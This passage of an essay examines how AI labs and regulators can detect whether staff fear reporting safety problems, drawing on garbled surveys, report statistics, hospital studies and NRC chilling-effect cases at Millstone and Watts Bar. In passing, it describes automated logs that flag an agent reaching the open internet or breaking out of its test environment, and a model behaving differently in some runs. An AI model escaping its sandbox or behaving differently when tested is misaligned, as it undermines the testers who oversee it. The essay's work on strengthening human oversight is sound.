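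A respondent reveals that the sensitive statement is true of her only if all five statements are. But people differ so much on the harmless statements that the method needs a very large group. If their answers typically vary by about one statement, the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) in a survey of 200 people is 14 percentage points, which would make an estimate of 20 percent almost useless.

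In randomised response, which Warner proposed in 1965, each person rolls a die in private, answers yes if it lands on 1 or 2, and otherwise tells the truth. A yes might then mean only that the person rolled a 1 or 2. The method relies on people with nothing to admit saying yes when they roll those numbers, but Boudreau and colleagues cite research by Chuang and others showing that many refuse. The more of them refuse, the more likely it is that a yes is a real admission. A manager who wanted a good result could also tell the whole team to answer no whatever they rolled.

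Garbling leaves this step to a computer. The software always records a yes as a yes, but it records each no as a yes with a fixed probability, g. Suppose 20 people out of 100 answer yes and g is 20 percent. The software turns about 16 of the 80 noes into yeses, so the recorded share, y, is 36 percent. If t is the share who really answered yes, then

y = t + (1 − t) × g

which rearranges to

t = (y − g) ÷ (1 − g)

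Here that is (0.36 − 0.20) ÷ 0.80, or 20 percent. The formula removes the yeses the software added, but it can't correct for people who still lied.

If a manager got hold of the records, 16 of the 36 people marked yes would have answered no, so he would be wrong about any one of them 44 percent of the time. The protection is stronger when few people have something to admit. If only two people out of 100 had answered yes, about 20 others would also be marked yes, and he would be wrong about nine times in ten. The drawback is that someone who answered no may be marked yes. A lab that garbles answers also can't follow up with individuals.

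Garbling also makes the estimate less precise, especially for small teams. Suppose that two people in a team of ten answer yes. The software has a 17 percent chance of changing none of the eight noes, which would make the estimate zero, and a 20 percent chance of changing three or more, which would make it at least 38 percent.

Boudreau and colleagues reduced this noise by setting the software in advance to record two of every ten consecutive answers as yes, whatever those people said. The only uncertainty left is how many of the two would have said yes anyway. The table gives the standard error of each version when everyone replies and 20 percent answer yes.

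| People surveyed | Each no changed at random | Exactly two in ten set in advance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 points | 7 points |
| 50 | 6 points | 3 points |
| 200 | 3 points | 1 point |

But fixing the number weakens the protection. If a manager knows that the software set two answers in a team of ten and sees five yeses, he can be sure that at least three people really said yes.

### Does garbling make people more honest?

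Chassang and Zehnder (2024), in *Secure Survey Design in Organizations*, tested these methods in a laboratory setting where fear of retaliation discouraged people from telling the truth. The published data come from 36 sessions with 720 students in Lausanne in 2015. Garbling produced better information than direct questions, as their theory predicted. Randomised response worked better than the theory predicted, which was that it would be no better than asking directly because people can undo it by refusing to give a false yes. In further sessions, where participants could learn from what others had done, their behaviour moved towards the theory's predictions.

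A lab that surveys its staff every few months gives them the same chance to learn, so randomised response might work in the first survey and fail by the fourth. In an earlier version of the study, Chassang and Zehnder (2019) concluded that organisations can't use randomised response systematically. They also found that some participants made false accusations, which slightly but persistently biased estimates of the survey method's effect.

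Boudreau and colleagues used garbling outside the laboratory. A large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh let them survey workers at two of its plants, and interviewers from a university institute phoned 2,245 workers outside working hours. The interviewers asked each worker whether their line supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year. The researchers randomly assigned workers either to answer directly or to have their answers garbled at a rate of 20 percent. Workers who answered directly and said yes also said whether they had told the company.

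| In the past year | Had told the company, by their own account | Said so when asked directly | Estimate from garbled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 3.7% | 8.7% | 13.5% |
| Physical harassment | 1.0% | 1.9% | 5.7% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.9% | 2.8% | 7.7% |

Garbling raised reports of threats by 45 percent, of physical harassment by 290 percent and of sexual harassment by 271 percent, compared with the plainest version of the direct survey. The company's own channels would have revealed only about a sixth of the physical harassment that the garbled survey did. Chatting about family and hobbies first to build trust had no clear effect, and neither did leaving out the question about which team the worker belonged to.

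The increases could partly reflect confusion, since workers had fewer than seven years of schooling on average and garbling is an odd idea. About 9 percent wrongly answered at least one of two test questions about it. When Boudreau and colleagues counted all of those workers as having answered no, the increases shrank to between 3.6 and 3.8 points for each kind of harassment.

Reassurance is another possible explanation, but the answers to a later question count against it. The script for the garbled survey told workers that the system made it "safe to report an issue", which might have encouraged them even if they ignored the rest. The interviewers then asked everyone directly about supervisors obstructing requests for leave, and the two groups answered alike. If the script had simply made workers more trusting, those who heard it should have reported more obstruction.

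*Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2025) is a plan for a larger trial that aims to give all groups assurances as similar as possible. The researchers planned to survey 5,377 workers and compare garbling rates of 1 and 20 percent. They also planned to ask about fatal accidents at the factory, which they could check against newspaper reports to see whether garbling encourages false answers.

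If workers turn out to be as frank at 1 percent, an employer could protect them with hardly any loss of precision. In a team of ten, the standard error would be 3 points instead of 14. I doubt this would reassure AI researchers, who would quickly realize that the software would probably change nobody's answer in a group that small. They might be easier to convince at 20 percent, provided an outsider they trust runs the software. The garment study shows why it matters who runs it. The researchers had to discard 101 interviews because one interviewer didn't follow the procedure for recording answers.

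Increases this large are unlikely at a lab. Very few garment workers admitted to physical harassment when asked directly, so the figure had plenty of room to triple. Over a quarter of NHS staff already decline to say they would feel secure raising a clinical concern, and a similar figure at a lab would have much less room to rise. Garbling should help most with the question people are least willing to answer truthfully, which in a lab is probably whether they withheld something. Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Social Desirability Atlas* that methods for reducing dishonest answers sometimes backfire by confusing people or making a question seem more sensitive.

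### A survey that a lab could run

Suppose a lab has 60 people in safety research and 60 in another research department. It hires an outside organisation to survey both groups every three months, starting before anyone has been dismissed. The survey takes two minutes and has four items.

| Item | What it measures | Method |
|---|---|---|
| In the past three months, did you notice a possible safety problem? | Whether there was anything to report | Direct |
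| In the past three months, did you keep such a problem from everyone with the power to act on it? | Silence | Garbled at 20 percent |
| If I raised a safety problem, I would expect to suffer for it. | Fear | Direct, on a scale of agreement |
| If I raised a safety problem, nobody would act on it. | Futility | Direct, on a scale of agreement |

The survey organisation should store answers to the first two items separately. If it kept them together, and a person had noticed no problem but was marked as withholding one, anyone reading the file could tell that her answer had been changed. That would leave fewer people to provide cover for those who really had kept quiet.

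The lab should also avoid linking one person's answers from survey to survey. The chance that the software changes the same person's no to a yes three times in a row is under 1 percent, so three yeses in a row would almost certainly be genuine. Without links, the lab can compare only each group's totals, which can improve because frightened people have left, so it could also ask everyone who resigns the same four questions.

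The early surveys are the most valuable part of the design and the easiest to put off. If a lab starts surveying only after a dismissal, it will have no earlier answers to compare with the new ones. The survey of Washington State nurses after Kimberly Hiatt's death had this problem.

Suppose the share of safety researchers who withheld a problem rises from 20 to 35 percent after the lab dismisses one of their colleagues, while the share in a comparison department rises from 15 to 20 percent. The safety group's increase is 10 points larger. If the software decides at random whether to change each "no" to "yes", the standard error of that difference is about 11 points, so chance could easily explain it. If the organisation fixes the number of changed answers in advance, the standard error falls to about 5 points, and the difference is fairly good evidence that something happened to the safety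 group specifically. These standard errors include only the noise from changing answers. People's circumstances also vary from quarter to quarter, which is a reason to run several surveys before the dismissal.

The other department is an imperfect comparison, because its staff will hear about the dismissal too. If it frightens them, subtracting their 5 points removes part of the effect the lab wants to measure. A similar team at another lab would be less exposed, though press coverage might reach it. Several labs could hire the same organisation and use the same four items, which would also let a team of eight contribute to a pooled result without getting a separate one.

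The lab should watch who replies as closely as what they answer. If the response rate in safety research drops from 80 to 55 percent after a dismissal but stays at 80 percent in another department, fear is a plausible reason, even if the answers look reassuring. A heavy workload before a release could have the same effect, so the lab should compare the drop with those before earlier releases. People also stop replying when earlier surveys have changed nothing. The US Office of Personnel Management advises agencies to share the results with staff, explain what they will and won't change, and report on what they did when the next survey comes round.

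## What a change in the number of reports can show

A survey works only if frightened people answer it honestly. Counting the reports that staff file avoids this problem, and most labs already have the records. But the number of reports depends on three things:

reports = problems × share noticed × share reported

Fear mainly lowers the share of problems that people report. The table shows four things that might happen on an invented safety team, which normally files 12 reports a quarter, after the lab dismisses a critic.

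| | Problems | Share noticed | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the dismissal | 40 | 50% | 60% | 12 |
| Staff are afraid to report | 40 | 50% | 42% | About 8 |
| The models have fewer problems | 28 | 50% | 60% | About 8 |
| Staff have less time for testing | 40 | 35% | 60% | About 8 |
| Staff are afraid, but there are more problems | 57 | 50% | 42% | 12 |

An executive who saw only the number of reports could not tell whether a drop came from frightened staff or safer models. If fear and problems both grew and the number stayed the same, she would think nothing had changed.

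### Better-led hospital units with more recorded errors

The classic example of this ambiguity is *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996), a study that didn't go as planned. Edmondson expected well-led hospital units to make fewer drug errors. Over six months, trained investigators looked for errors in eight units at two teaching hospitals by reading patients' charts, visiting the units every day and collecting confidential written reports. The units ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 detected errors per 1,000 patient days.

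Edmondson also surveyed the staff. Contrary to what she expected, units where staff rated their nurse manager's coaching more highly had more detected errors, with a correlation of 0.74 (a correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly). Sicker patients did not explain the correlation. Edmondson concluded that staff in those units were probably more willing to disclose their mistakes.

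How investigators found the errors supports this reading. The correlation with coaching was 0.79 for errors they knew about only because staff had volunteered them, but 0.31, which could easily be chance, for errors that also turned up in the charts. If good managers had caused more mistakes, those mistakes should have appeared in the charts too. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error counts nor the survey, ranked the units by how openly people discussed mistakes. That ranking closely matched the error rates, with one unit clearly out of place. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said her manager made her feel "on trial".

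But with only eight units, the true correlation behind the 0.31 could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.8, so it may not differ from the 0.79. Only 55 percent of staff returned the survey. Edmondson wrote that nobody could separate actual errors from detected ones in her data, so the open units may have made fewer mistakes, more mistakes or the same number. She also compared units at one time and did not follow a unit before and after its manager punished someone.

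### Companies with more reports and fewer lawsuits

Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, examined nearly two million internal reports to more than 1,000 listed US companies. Companies with more reports later had fewer material lawsuits and government fines, and paid less in both. This suggests that more reports don't only mean more problems, which should have led to more lawsuits.

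*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) summarizes an earlier version of Stubben and Welch's study. It reports that companies that used their internal reporting systems one standard deviation more than average had 6.9 percent fewer pending lawsuits over three years and paid 20.4 percent less in settlements. One standard deviation is roughly the difference between a typical company and one in the top sixth. Stubben and Welch suggest that reports let managers deal with problems before they become expensive.

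Good management could also explain both results. A company that treats its staff decently probably advertises its hotline and gets sued less, even if no report ever prevents a lawsuit. The companies that used their hotlines more were also older and more profitable, and statistical adjustment can't remove every such difference. The reports also weren't much like those a safety team would make. About 55 percent concerned personnel matters such as harassment, which often lead to lawsuits, while a report of six odd test runs rarely does.

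In *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015) found essentially no correlation (−0.01) between how many incidents an English hospital reported and its death rate, adjusted for how ill its patients were. They write in the abstract that hospitals with more reports faced fewer legal claims, but their detailed results show no significant link between claims and the total reporting rate. They advised against using reporting rates to judge hospital safety.

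Reporting was lower at hospitals where more staff said that the employer punished people involved in incidents, as one would expect if fear discourages reporting. But the correlation was only −0.18, which would account for about 3 percent of the variation between hospitals. Someone using reporting rates alone to identify the hospitals where staff were afraid would do little better than guessing.

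### Measures more useful than a total

The nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades AI companies on safety. One criterion in its *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) is whether a company tracks measures such as the outcomes of reports, the share made anonymously and cases of retaliation, "not just volume". Nearly every company scored zero on this criterion. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports insiders, rates six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, in its *AI Companies* and found that none published the outcomes of its internal reporting.

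A lab that wanted to do better could track six measures. Each can change because of fear, but also for harmless reasons.

| Measure | Change that could be a sign of fear | Harmless cause of the same change |
|---|---|---|
| Staff reports per independently detected incident | Falls | Staff assume the lab already knows |
| Share of reports made anonymously | Rises | People who used to keep quiet start to trust the anonymous form |
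| Share of concerns that go outside first | Rises | A regulator opens an easier channel |
| Time from discovery to report | Lengthens | Results become harder to check |
| Share that investigators substantiate | Rises, because people hold back weaker cases | Staff learn to write better reports |
| Concerns first revealed in exit interviews | Rise | More people leave |

Fear can also make some of these measures look better. If five reports arrive 2, 3, 8, 30 and 60 days after someone notices a problem, the median delay is 8 days. Concerns that are never reported have no delay to measure, so if a dismissal silences the two most hesitant people, the median falls to 3 days and the lab appears to have become more open.

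NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) also gives a median delay of 8 days, but NAVEX, which sells reporting systems, counts from the incident rather than from its discovery. The difference matters in a lab, where a researcher may discover in June that a model misbehaved in March.

The anonymous share of reports has a similar weakness, because it can rise by nearly the same amount whether the lab loses reports or gains them. If a team files 12 reports, three of them anonymous, the share is 25 percent. It rises to 43 percent if five people who used to sign their reports fall silent, and to 40 percent if nobody falls silent and three new people report anonymously. The share also depends on what the lab counts. The median in NAVEX's data is 71 percent for reports made online but only 3 percent for those made in person, by email and through other informal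 channels, so a lab will seem to have less anonymous reporting as soon as it starts recording conversations with managers.

Investigators' decisions affect the share of reports they substantiate. NAVEX's customers substantiated a median of 44 percent of the allegations on which they reached a conclusion in 2025, but only 16 percent of all allegations of retaliation. Most of the retaliation complaints may have been mistaken, but retaliation is also hard to prove, and the company investigating it is the one accused.

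A lab can't easily count concerns that staff took outside first, because it hears about them only if the outsider gets in touch or publishes. It would also have to leave out conversations that are part of someone's job, such as those with an evaluator it has hired. According to AIWI, three quarters of the people who received whistleblower awards from the US financial regulator in 2021 had tried internal channels first. But their information led to successful cases, and they may have been more persistent than most.

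People in exit interviews no longer fear dismissal, though some still want a good reference or own stock in the company. A lab should track the percentage of leavers who reveal a new concern. If two of five do so one year and three of twelve the next, the number has risen but the percentage has fallen from 40 to 25.

Comparing staff reports with independently detected incidents is probably the most useful of the six, because it separates the reporting rate from the number of problems. Inspectors at the US health department did something close to this for HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*. They identified harm to patients by reviewing the cases of 770 people who left hospital in October 2018, then asked the hospitals whether their own systems had recorded it. Of the 266 events the inspectors had answers about, 49 percent were missing from the hospitals' systems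 and another 16 percent were unclear, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*.

Staff had not considered what happened to be harm in 46 percent of the missing events, so fear was not the obvious explanation. The measure depends on both the share of events that staff notice and the share of those that they report. A lab with a low figure would still need to find out whether its staff had noticed problems and kept quiet or had not noticed them.

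### Comparing the team with an unaffected one

A lab can check whether reports fell for some general reason by comparing the safety team with a team that the dismissal did not affect. In an invented case, a safety team files 48 reports in the year before a dismissal and 32 in the year after. Reports from another research department fall by 10 percent, from 60 to 54. Without the dismissal, the safety team's reports might also have fallen by 10 percent, to about 43. The shortfall from that estimate is 11 reports, or 26 percent.

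But some of the missing reports may be ones the critic would have written. If he wrote eight of the original 48, his colleagues wrote 40, and a 10 percent fall would have left 36. They wrote 32, so the shortfall among the people who stayed is only 11 percent. The lab has still lost the critic's eight reports a year, but not because his colleagues were afraid. The same correction applies to anyone else who left.

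Comparing the team with the other department also helps account for seasonal changes. October was the busiest month in NAVEX's 2025 data, with 9.5 percent of the year's reports, while the quietest month had 7.5 percent. A lab that dismissed someone at the end of October and compared November's reports with October's could mistake a seasonal drop for an effect of fear.

A comparison team can't correct for changes that affect only the safety team, such as a new model with unusual faults or a simpler form for reporting them. *Voluntary Medical Incident Reporting Tool to Improve Physician Reporting of Medical Errors* describes this problem in an emergency department where reports increased. The researchers could not tell how much of the increase came from a better safety culture and how much from the better reporting system. As with surveys, the dismissal may frighten the comparison team too.

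### Why one quarter is too short

Small teams file so few reports that chance can hide a large change. If reports arrive independently at an average of m per quarter, the chance of getting exactly k in one quarter is

e^(−m) × m^k ÷ k!

If a team files an average of 12 reports a quarter and the counts follow a Poisson distribution, it will file six or fewer in about 4.6 percent of quarters even if nothing has changed, and seven or fewer in about 9 percent. A lab that wants to raise a false alarm no more than 5 percent of the time (a one-sided 5 percent test) should therefore react only to counts of six or fewer.

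Suppose fear cuts reporting by 30 percent, so the average falls to 8.4. The team would then file six or fewer reports in only about 27 percent of quarters, so the lab would miss the fall about 73 percent of the time. Even if reporting halved, the lab would still miss it about 39 percent of the time. An executive who says that reports showed "no significant change" after a dismissal may therefore be right about the statistics even if the team is frightened.

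Waiting longer helps, as the table shows for a 30 percent fall.

| Period after the dismissal | Reports expected if nothing changed | Number that would trigger the test | Chance of detecting the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 12 | 6 or fewer | 27% |
| Two quarters | 24 | 15 or fewer | 39% |
| One year | 48 | 36 or fewer | 70% |
| Two years | 96 | 79 or fewer | 93% |

These figures are optimistic because they assume that the lab knows the normal rate exactly. In practice, it has to estimate the rate from earlier reports, which also vary by chance. A comparison team adds its own random variation. If each team normally files 48 reports a year, and the lab compares one year before the dismissal with one year after, the chance of detecting the fall drops from 70 to roughly 32 percent. Reports also tend to come in clusters, since one bad model can prompt five in a week, which makes the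 total vary even more. The lab may also release several models during the year it waits for an answer. If the fear fades after six months, a full year's total will partly hide the drop in reports.

Several labs could get an answer sooner by pooling their figures. If four labs had each dismissed a critic and each expected 12 reports in the following quarter, together they would expect 48, as many as one lab would expect in a year. If reporting fell by 30 percent at all four, the pooled test would have the same 70 percent chance of detecting the fall. The labs would have to count each quarter from the date of that lab's dismissal and leave out labs that had not dismissed a critic. If all four were pooled but only one had dismissed a critic, the chance would be about 12 percent, because reporting at the other three would not have fallen.

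Pooling also requires the labs to count the same things. In 2025, NAVEX customers that record concerns from every source, including conversations and emails, had a median of 2.36 reports per 100 employees, compared with 1.06 for those that record only hotline and online reports. If a lab switched methods during the study, the switch could easily change its count more than the dismissal did.

Automatic logs can help a lab detect a drop in reporting sooner. Some labs already run software that flags certain events, such as an agent reaching the open internet during a test. Suppose the software flags 30 incidents a quarter and staff normally report half of them without being asked. If fear cuts that share by 30 percent, from 50 to 35 percent, a statistical test on one quarter's data has about a 51 percent chance of detecting the fall. Comparing reports with the log would also keep the lab from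 mistaking a quarter with few incidents for one in which staff stayed silent.

However, the software detects only what its designers programmed it to detect. It would flag an agent that broke out of its test environment, but probably not a model that behaved slightly better in 6 runs out of 200. Staff also have little to gain by hiding an incident they know the software has recorded. They might keep reporting those incidents faithfully while saying nothing about ambiguous results, which frightened staff are likely to stop reporting first.

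### When the number becomes a target

Executives who know that silence can be a bad sign may be tempted to set a target for more reports, but staff can meet it without becoming more willing to raise serious concerns. If a team whose serious reports have fallen from 12 to 8 must file 20 a quarter, it can add 12 about missing documentation and untidy code. The total would then be two thirds higher than before the dismissal. The share that investigators substantiate might rise too, since missing documentation is easy to confirm. NAVEX's customers have received reports about feral cats in the car park and too few snacks in the break room, and a target would encourage more reports like these.

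Targets for fewer reports are just as easy to meet. Stubben and Welch wrote in a 2018 NAVEX article that many executive teams had told their compliance officers that the goal was zero reports. A company can achieve this by not telling employees that the reporting system exists or by making them uncomfortable about using it. A manager whose bonus depends on the number of reports can ask people to mention problems to him privately instead of writing them down.

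A lab can make this harder by keeping report counts out of bonuses and performance reviews, and by having an outsider grade how serious the concerns are in a random sample of reports, without knowing which came before the dismissal. A dozen complaints about documentation then could not make up for four missing warnings. If the outsider could also read the test results behind each report, she would notice when a researcher had described a worrying pattern as just sensitivity to prompt wording.

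## What nuclear regulators do after a whistleblower is punished

When a US nuclear plant punishes a worker who raised a safety concern, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's reactors, looks into whether the punishment was retaliation and whether the case has silenced anyone else. The NRC treats this silencing as a safety matter because a plant whose workers are afraid to speak up may lose a valuable source of information.

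In its policy statement *Freedom of Employees in the Nuclear Industry to Raise Safety Concerns* (1996), the NRC told plants to maintain a safety-conscious work environment, in which employees feel free to raise concerns with their managers and the NRC without fear of retaliation. The NRC's *Order Requiring Independent Third-Party Oversight of Northeast Nuclear Energy Company's Implementation* (1996) gives a fuller definition, under which managers must also review concerns promptly, give priority to the most serious and tell employees the outcome. The fuller definition therefore addresses employees' belief that raising concerns is futile as well as their fear of retaliation.

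### The chilling effect letter

If the Labor Department or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) finds that a plant punished someone for raising a concern, the NRC asks the company whether other workers are now afraid to raise concerns and what the company has done about that. In July 1997, for example, the NRC asked the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a power company owned by the federal government, how it was keeping one employee's case from discouraging others from speaking up. TVA had re-employed him by July 2001.

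The NRC can also act without any finding of retaliation. In 2000 its investigators identified no violations at a research reactor, but they found that staff were reluctant to raise safety concerns for fear of retaliation, so the NRC wrote to the reactor's managers. This is useful in disputed cases, because retaliation is hard to prove even for a regulator with its own investigators. In 2020 the NRC cited TVA for four violations of its rule against retaliation. A licensing board ruled for TVA on three of them, and the NRC withdrew all four in November 2021, according to Pillsbury's *NRC Rescinds Entire Enforcement Action Against TVA*.

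A chilling effect letter is the NRC's public warning that workers at a plant may be afraid to speak. To decide whether a plant needs one, NRC staff start with the concerns workers have sent the agency, which it calls allegations. According to the NRC's *Allegation Manual* (2016), they compare the number from people on site with the median for the reactor industry. A site with one reactor stands out if it has more than 2.25 times the median, and a site with three reactors if it has more than 4.5 times. If the median were three, the one-reactor site would stand out with at least seven allegations and the three-reactor site with at least 14.

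Regulatory staff also check whether allegations are rising, how many are anonymous and whether workers are using the plant's own channels less. After an event that might have frightened people, they consider how many workers saw it, how notorious it became and how much influence the person responsible has. Power Magazine's *Safety Culture Scrutinized at U.S. Nuclear Plant* reports that Wolf Creek, a plant in Kansas, received a letter in August 2013 partly because allegations had risen since 2010.

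More reports to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission are a bad sign, because a worker who trusts her manager has less reason to call the agency. But a plant where people are too frightened to call anyone would not stand out by its number of reports.

Inspectors can look for that kind of fear by interviewing workers, alone or in groups, without their managers present. For comparison, they may also interview a department where nobody suspects a problem. They ask how many people are reluctant to speak, which channels they avoid and what kinds of concern they keep to themselves. The NRC has usually treated negative answers from at least 20 percent of the affected group as a sign of a possible problem. On a team of eight, two people would be enough. Reluctance to tell a supervisor worries the NRC more than reluctance to use an employee concerns programme, presumably because most problems reach the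 supervisor first.

When deciding whether to send a letter, the NRC gives the most weight to whether the company is already repairing the damage. It also considers whether a letter would do harm, since workers at a healthy plant might become nervous if a regulator told them their colleagues were afraid.

The company normally has 30 days to reply to the letter. It has to tell the affected workers about the letter, have people from outside their department assess the problem, and explain how it will know whether its remedies worked. NRC staff then check whether the company asked suitable questions of a representative group, and they may repeat some of the interviews. They close the matter when the company has made "reasonable progress", which does not require a specific survey score or number of reports. The NRC (1997) proposed standard warning signs and remedies for all plants, but withdrew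 the proposal after public comments.

Parts of this system may be changing. An executive order gave the NRC until November 2026 to finish overhauling its rules, according to the Clean Air Task Force's *Actions to Address Executive Order 14300*.

### Millstone, 1996 to 1999

At Millstone, a plant with three reactors in Waterford, Connecticut, the NRC went much further than sending a letter. Since 1991, Northeast Nuclear Energy, which ran the plant, had been reviewing how it treated employees who raised safety concerns. The company found that managers tended to punish them and often failed to fix the problems. Employees believed that managers who retaliated escaped proper discipline. The NRC was receiving an average of 42 allegations a year about the plant.

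By the end of March 1996 all three reactors at Millstone were shut, one initially for refuelling and the other two because of doubts about safety equipment. In June the NRC put Millstone in a category of plants that could not restart without approval from the NRC's commissioners. In October the agency ordered the company to write a plan for handling concerns and preventing retaliation, and to pay an independent organisation to oversee the plan.

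To keep the oversight independent, the order required the NRC to approve the overseer and excluded staff with any previous involvement in the work they would be checking. The overseer had to send its findings to the company and the NRC at the same time, so managers could not soften them first. The company chose Little Harbor Consultants. Travers (1999), in *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight of Northeast Nuclear Energy Company's*, notes that the contract barred the firm from further work at the owner's plants for a year after the order ended, so that it would have no reason to please a future client.

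The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Safety Culture* (2017) reports that the NRC also imposed a fine of $2.1 million, then a record, for the plant's many safety problems. The shutdown cost far more, and the repairs and lost revenue nearly bankrupted the owner.

To restart the plant, the company had to show that employees were willing to raise concerns, that managers resolved them, that its special programme dealt with concerns that managers had not resolved, and that it could find and fix problems in departments where people were afraid. *Selected Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station Unit 3* (Callan, 1998) describes how Little Harbor graded the plant on these criteria, from red to green. The firm interviewed 239 workers in the summer of 1997 and 298 in February 1998, sat in on meetings and investigated new complaints of retaliation.

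The company kept disciplining people in ways that alarmed their colleagues, which led to new complaints to investigate. In the summer of 1997 it disciplined current and former training staff and two contractors who worked on valves. It later decided that it had treated the contractors inappropriately and reversed the action against them. The company then set up a board to review serious disciplinary measures, from written reprimands to dismissals, before managers carried them out. The board considered whether each measure might be retaliation and, separately, whether it might frighten other people. A panel of employees also ran quick surveys after well-known incidents to see whether colleagues had become more afraid.

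An AI lab could adopt both ideas without waiting for a regulator. Such a board could let a justified dismissal go ahead while making managers decide beforehand what to tell the rest of the team.

The commissioners let one reactor restart in June 1998, and Little Harbor stayed on. In January 1999 Travers, the NRC's most senior staff official, recommended ending the order because the improvement had lasted seven months, though he saw "some fragility" in the new programmes. The commissioners agreed, but Little Harbor's audits and the NRC's own inspections continued.

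### Did Millstone's workers report more?

Several of the measures that improved at Millstone recorded people's opinions. For example, 88 percent of the people contacted about the concerns programme said they would use it again, and employees' average rating of their managers rose from 4.71 to 5.80 on an eight-point scale. But many of these people's jobs probably depended on the plant reopening, which gave them a reason to answer favourably. Little Harbor held its first interviews eight months after the order, so they could not show how frightened people had been beforehand.

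The number of departments on the company's list of problem areas also fell from 33 to nine, partly because the company had stopped adding departments where it caught the trouble early.

The numbers of concerns raised are better evidence because they show what workers did. The table uses Callan's figures, and the third row assumes that nobody took the same concern to both places.

| | 1996 | 1997 | January and February 1998 |
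|---|---|---|---|
| Concerns raised with the company's programme | 96 | 199 | 47 |
| Allegations sent to the NRC | 71 | 74 | 10 |
| Share that went to the NRC | 43% | 27% | 18% |

Concerns raised inside the company doubled in a year, while the number going to the NRC barely changed. The company had substantiated 55 percent of the internal concerns from each year, so the additional ones seem to have been about as well founded as the earlier ones. This is what one would expect if workers had begun to trust the company's own channel. (Elsewhere in the same paper, Callan puts the 1997 figure at about 14 a month, or 168 for the year, which would still be a large rise.)

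But other things had changed besides the level of fear. The programme had grown from three or four full-time staff to about 25, and managers were urging people to use it. The plant was also undergoing a huge repair effort, so there were probably more problems to notice and more people looking for them. Any of these changes could have raised the number of reports without raising the reporting rate.

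Allegations to the NRC fell substantially in the second half of 1998, which is even harder to interpret. Travers counted the drop as a sign of success, but fewer problems or more fear could also have caused it. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #8*, the NRC received four allegations about Millstone in 2010, 11 in 2011 and 19 in 2012. All three are far below the 74 of 1997, but they are counts rather than reporting rates.

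In August 1996 the NRC had ordered a separate, independent check of Millstone's design. It could have come closer to a reporting rate by counting how many of the faults found there were already in the plant's records, as US health inspectors did with harm to patients. Without figures of that kind, Millstone is fairly good evidence that workers used the internal channel more, but weak evidence that they withheld fewer of the problems they saw.

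### Watts Bar, 2016

On 4 January 2016, the inspector general of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) received a complaint about a "chilled/hostile" environment among the operators at Watts Bar, a nuclear plant in Tennessee. The inspector general's office investigated and passed information to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, according to its *Request for Final Action* (2017). TVA was then finishing the tests it needed to start the plant's second reactor. According to Electricity Forum's *TVA will outline changes made to limit chilling environment*, TVA later acknowledged that some workers may have felt intimidated, or felt that production came before safety.

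On 23 March, the NRC's regional administrator wrote to TVA in *Chilled Work Environment for Raising and Addressing Safety Concerns* (2016) that operators feared retaliation and did not feel that anyone was addressing their concerns. The NRC had found no serious safety violations at that point, but worried that people outside the control room were influencing the licensed operators inside it. It asked TVA for an independent assessment, a check on other departments and an account of how well its existing channels had worked. TVA sent its *Response to NRC Letter Concerning a Chilled Work Environment* (2016) on 22 April, the deadline.

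The letter also asked whether TVA was complying with a 2009 order that required it to review proposed punishments for their effect on colleagues before carrying them out, much as Millstone's board had done. According to a later review by the TVA Office of the Inspector General, TVA concluded that it had not put all of the order into practice effectively. Chattanoogan's *NRC Issues TVA Confirmatory Order* dates the failure at Watts Bar from November 2014 to August 2016, so it continued about five months after the letter arrived. Lochbaum (2017), in *Tennessee Valley Authority’s Nuclear Safety Culture Déjà vu*, acknowledges that TVA had a written procedure, but TVA was not following all of it.

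Thirteen months after the letter, the inspector general reported that TVA had still not restored a proper safety culture at the plant. *Watts Bar Lacks a Proper Safety Culture* (Lochbaum, 2017) highlights the finding that none of TVA's 51 planned remedies concerned its upper management. The NRC issued a new order in July 2017, and TVA was still briefing the agency on its progress in October 2018, according to the Southeast Compact Commission's *Public Meeting Held Re Safety Concerns at Watts Bar Nuclear Power Plant*.

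The letter made the problem public, showed operators that the NRC was watching, and led to the discovery that TVA had neglected the earlier order, but it did not fix the problem quickly. It is unclear whether operators reported more after the letter, since an inspector can find that people are still afraid even when some have started to speak.

The NRC later fined TVA nearly $1 million over an episode that suggests why it matters when operators stay silent. RadWaste Monitor reports that a shift manager told operators to go ahead with a procedure although nobody had confirmed that they could control the water level in part of the reactor system. The water then rose uncontrollably. The NRC's investigators linked the episode to a chilled work environment, though a team that spoke freely might have made the same mistake.

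### What an AI overseer would need

At Millstone, the NRC could keep the reactors shut until it was satisfied. The letter to Watts Bar did not stop TVA from running the plant, and progress there was slower. A company that loses money every day has an obvious reason to hurry, but two cases can't prove that the shutdown made the difference, and Millstone's owner also spent far more on its recovery. An AI overseer would have similar leverage only if it could hold up a release or restrict a model already in use. Without that power, it could still send a letter, but a lab might prefer a few days of bad publicity to a delay.

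The NRC also keeps resident inspectors at nuclear plants. They attend routine meetings so often that people are used to them, whereas a visiting team can change how everyone behaves. Under the NRC's *Management of Allegations* (2024), managers tell resident inspectors about open allegations and past trends at their plant, so they know which departments to watch. At an AI lab with a resident inspector, the researcher with the six odd runs could mention them to the inspector over lunch. An evaluator who visited for two weeks before each release would mostly see what the lab had arranged to show her.

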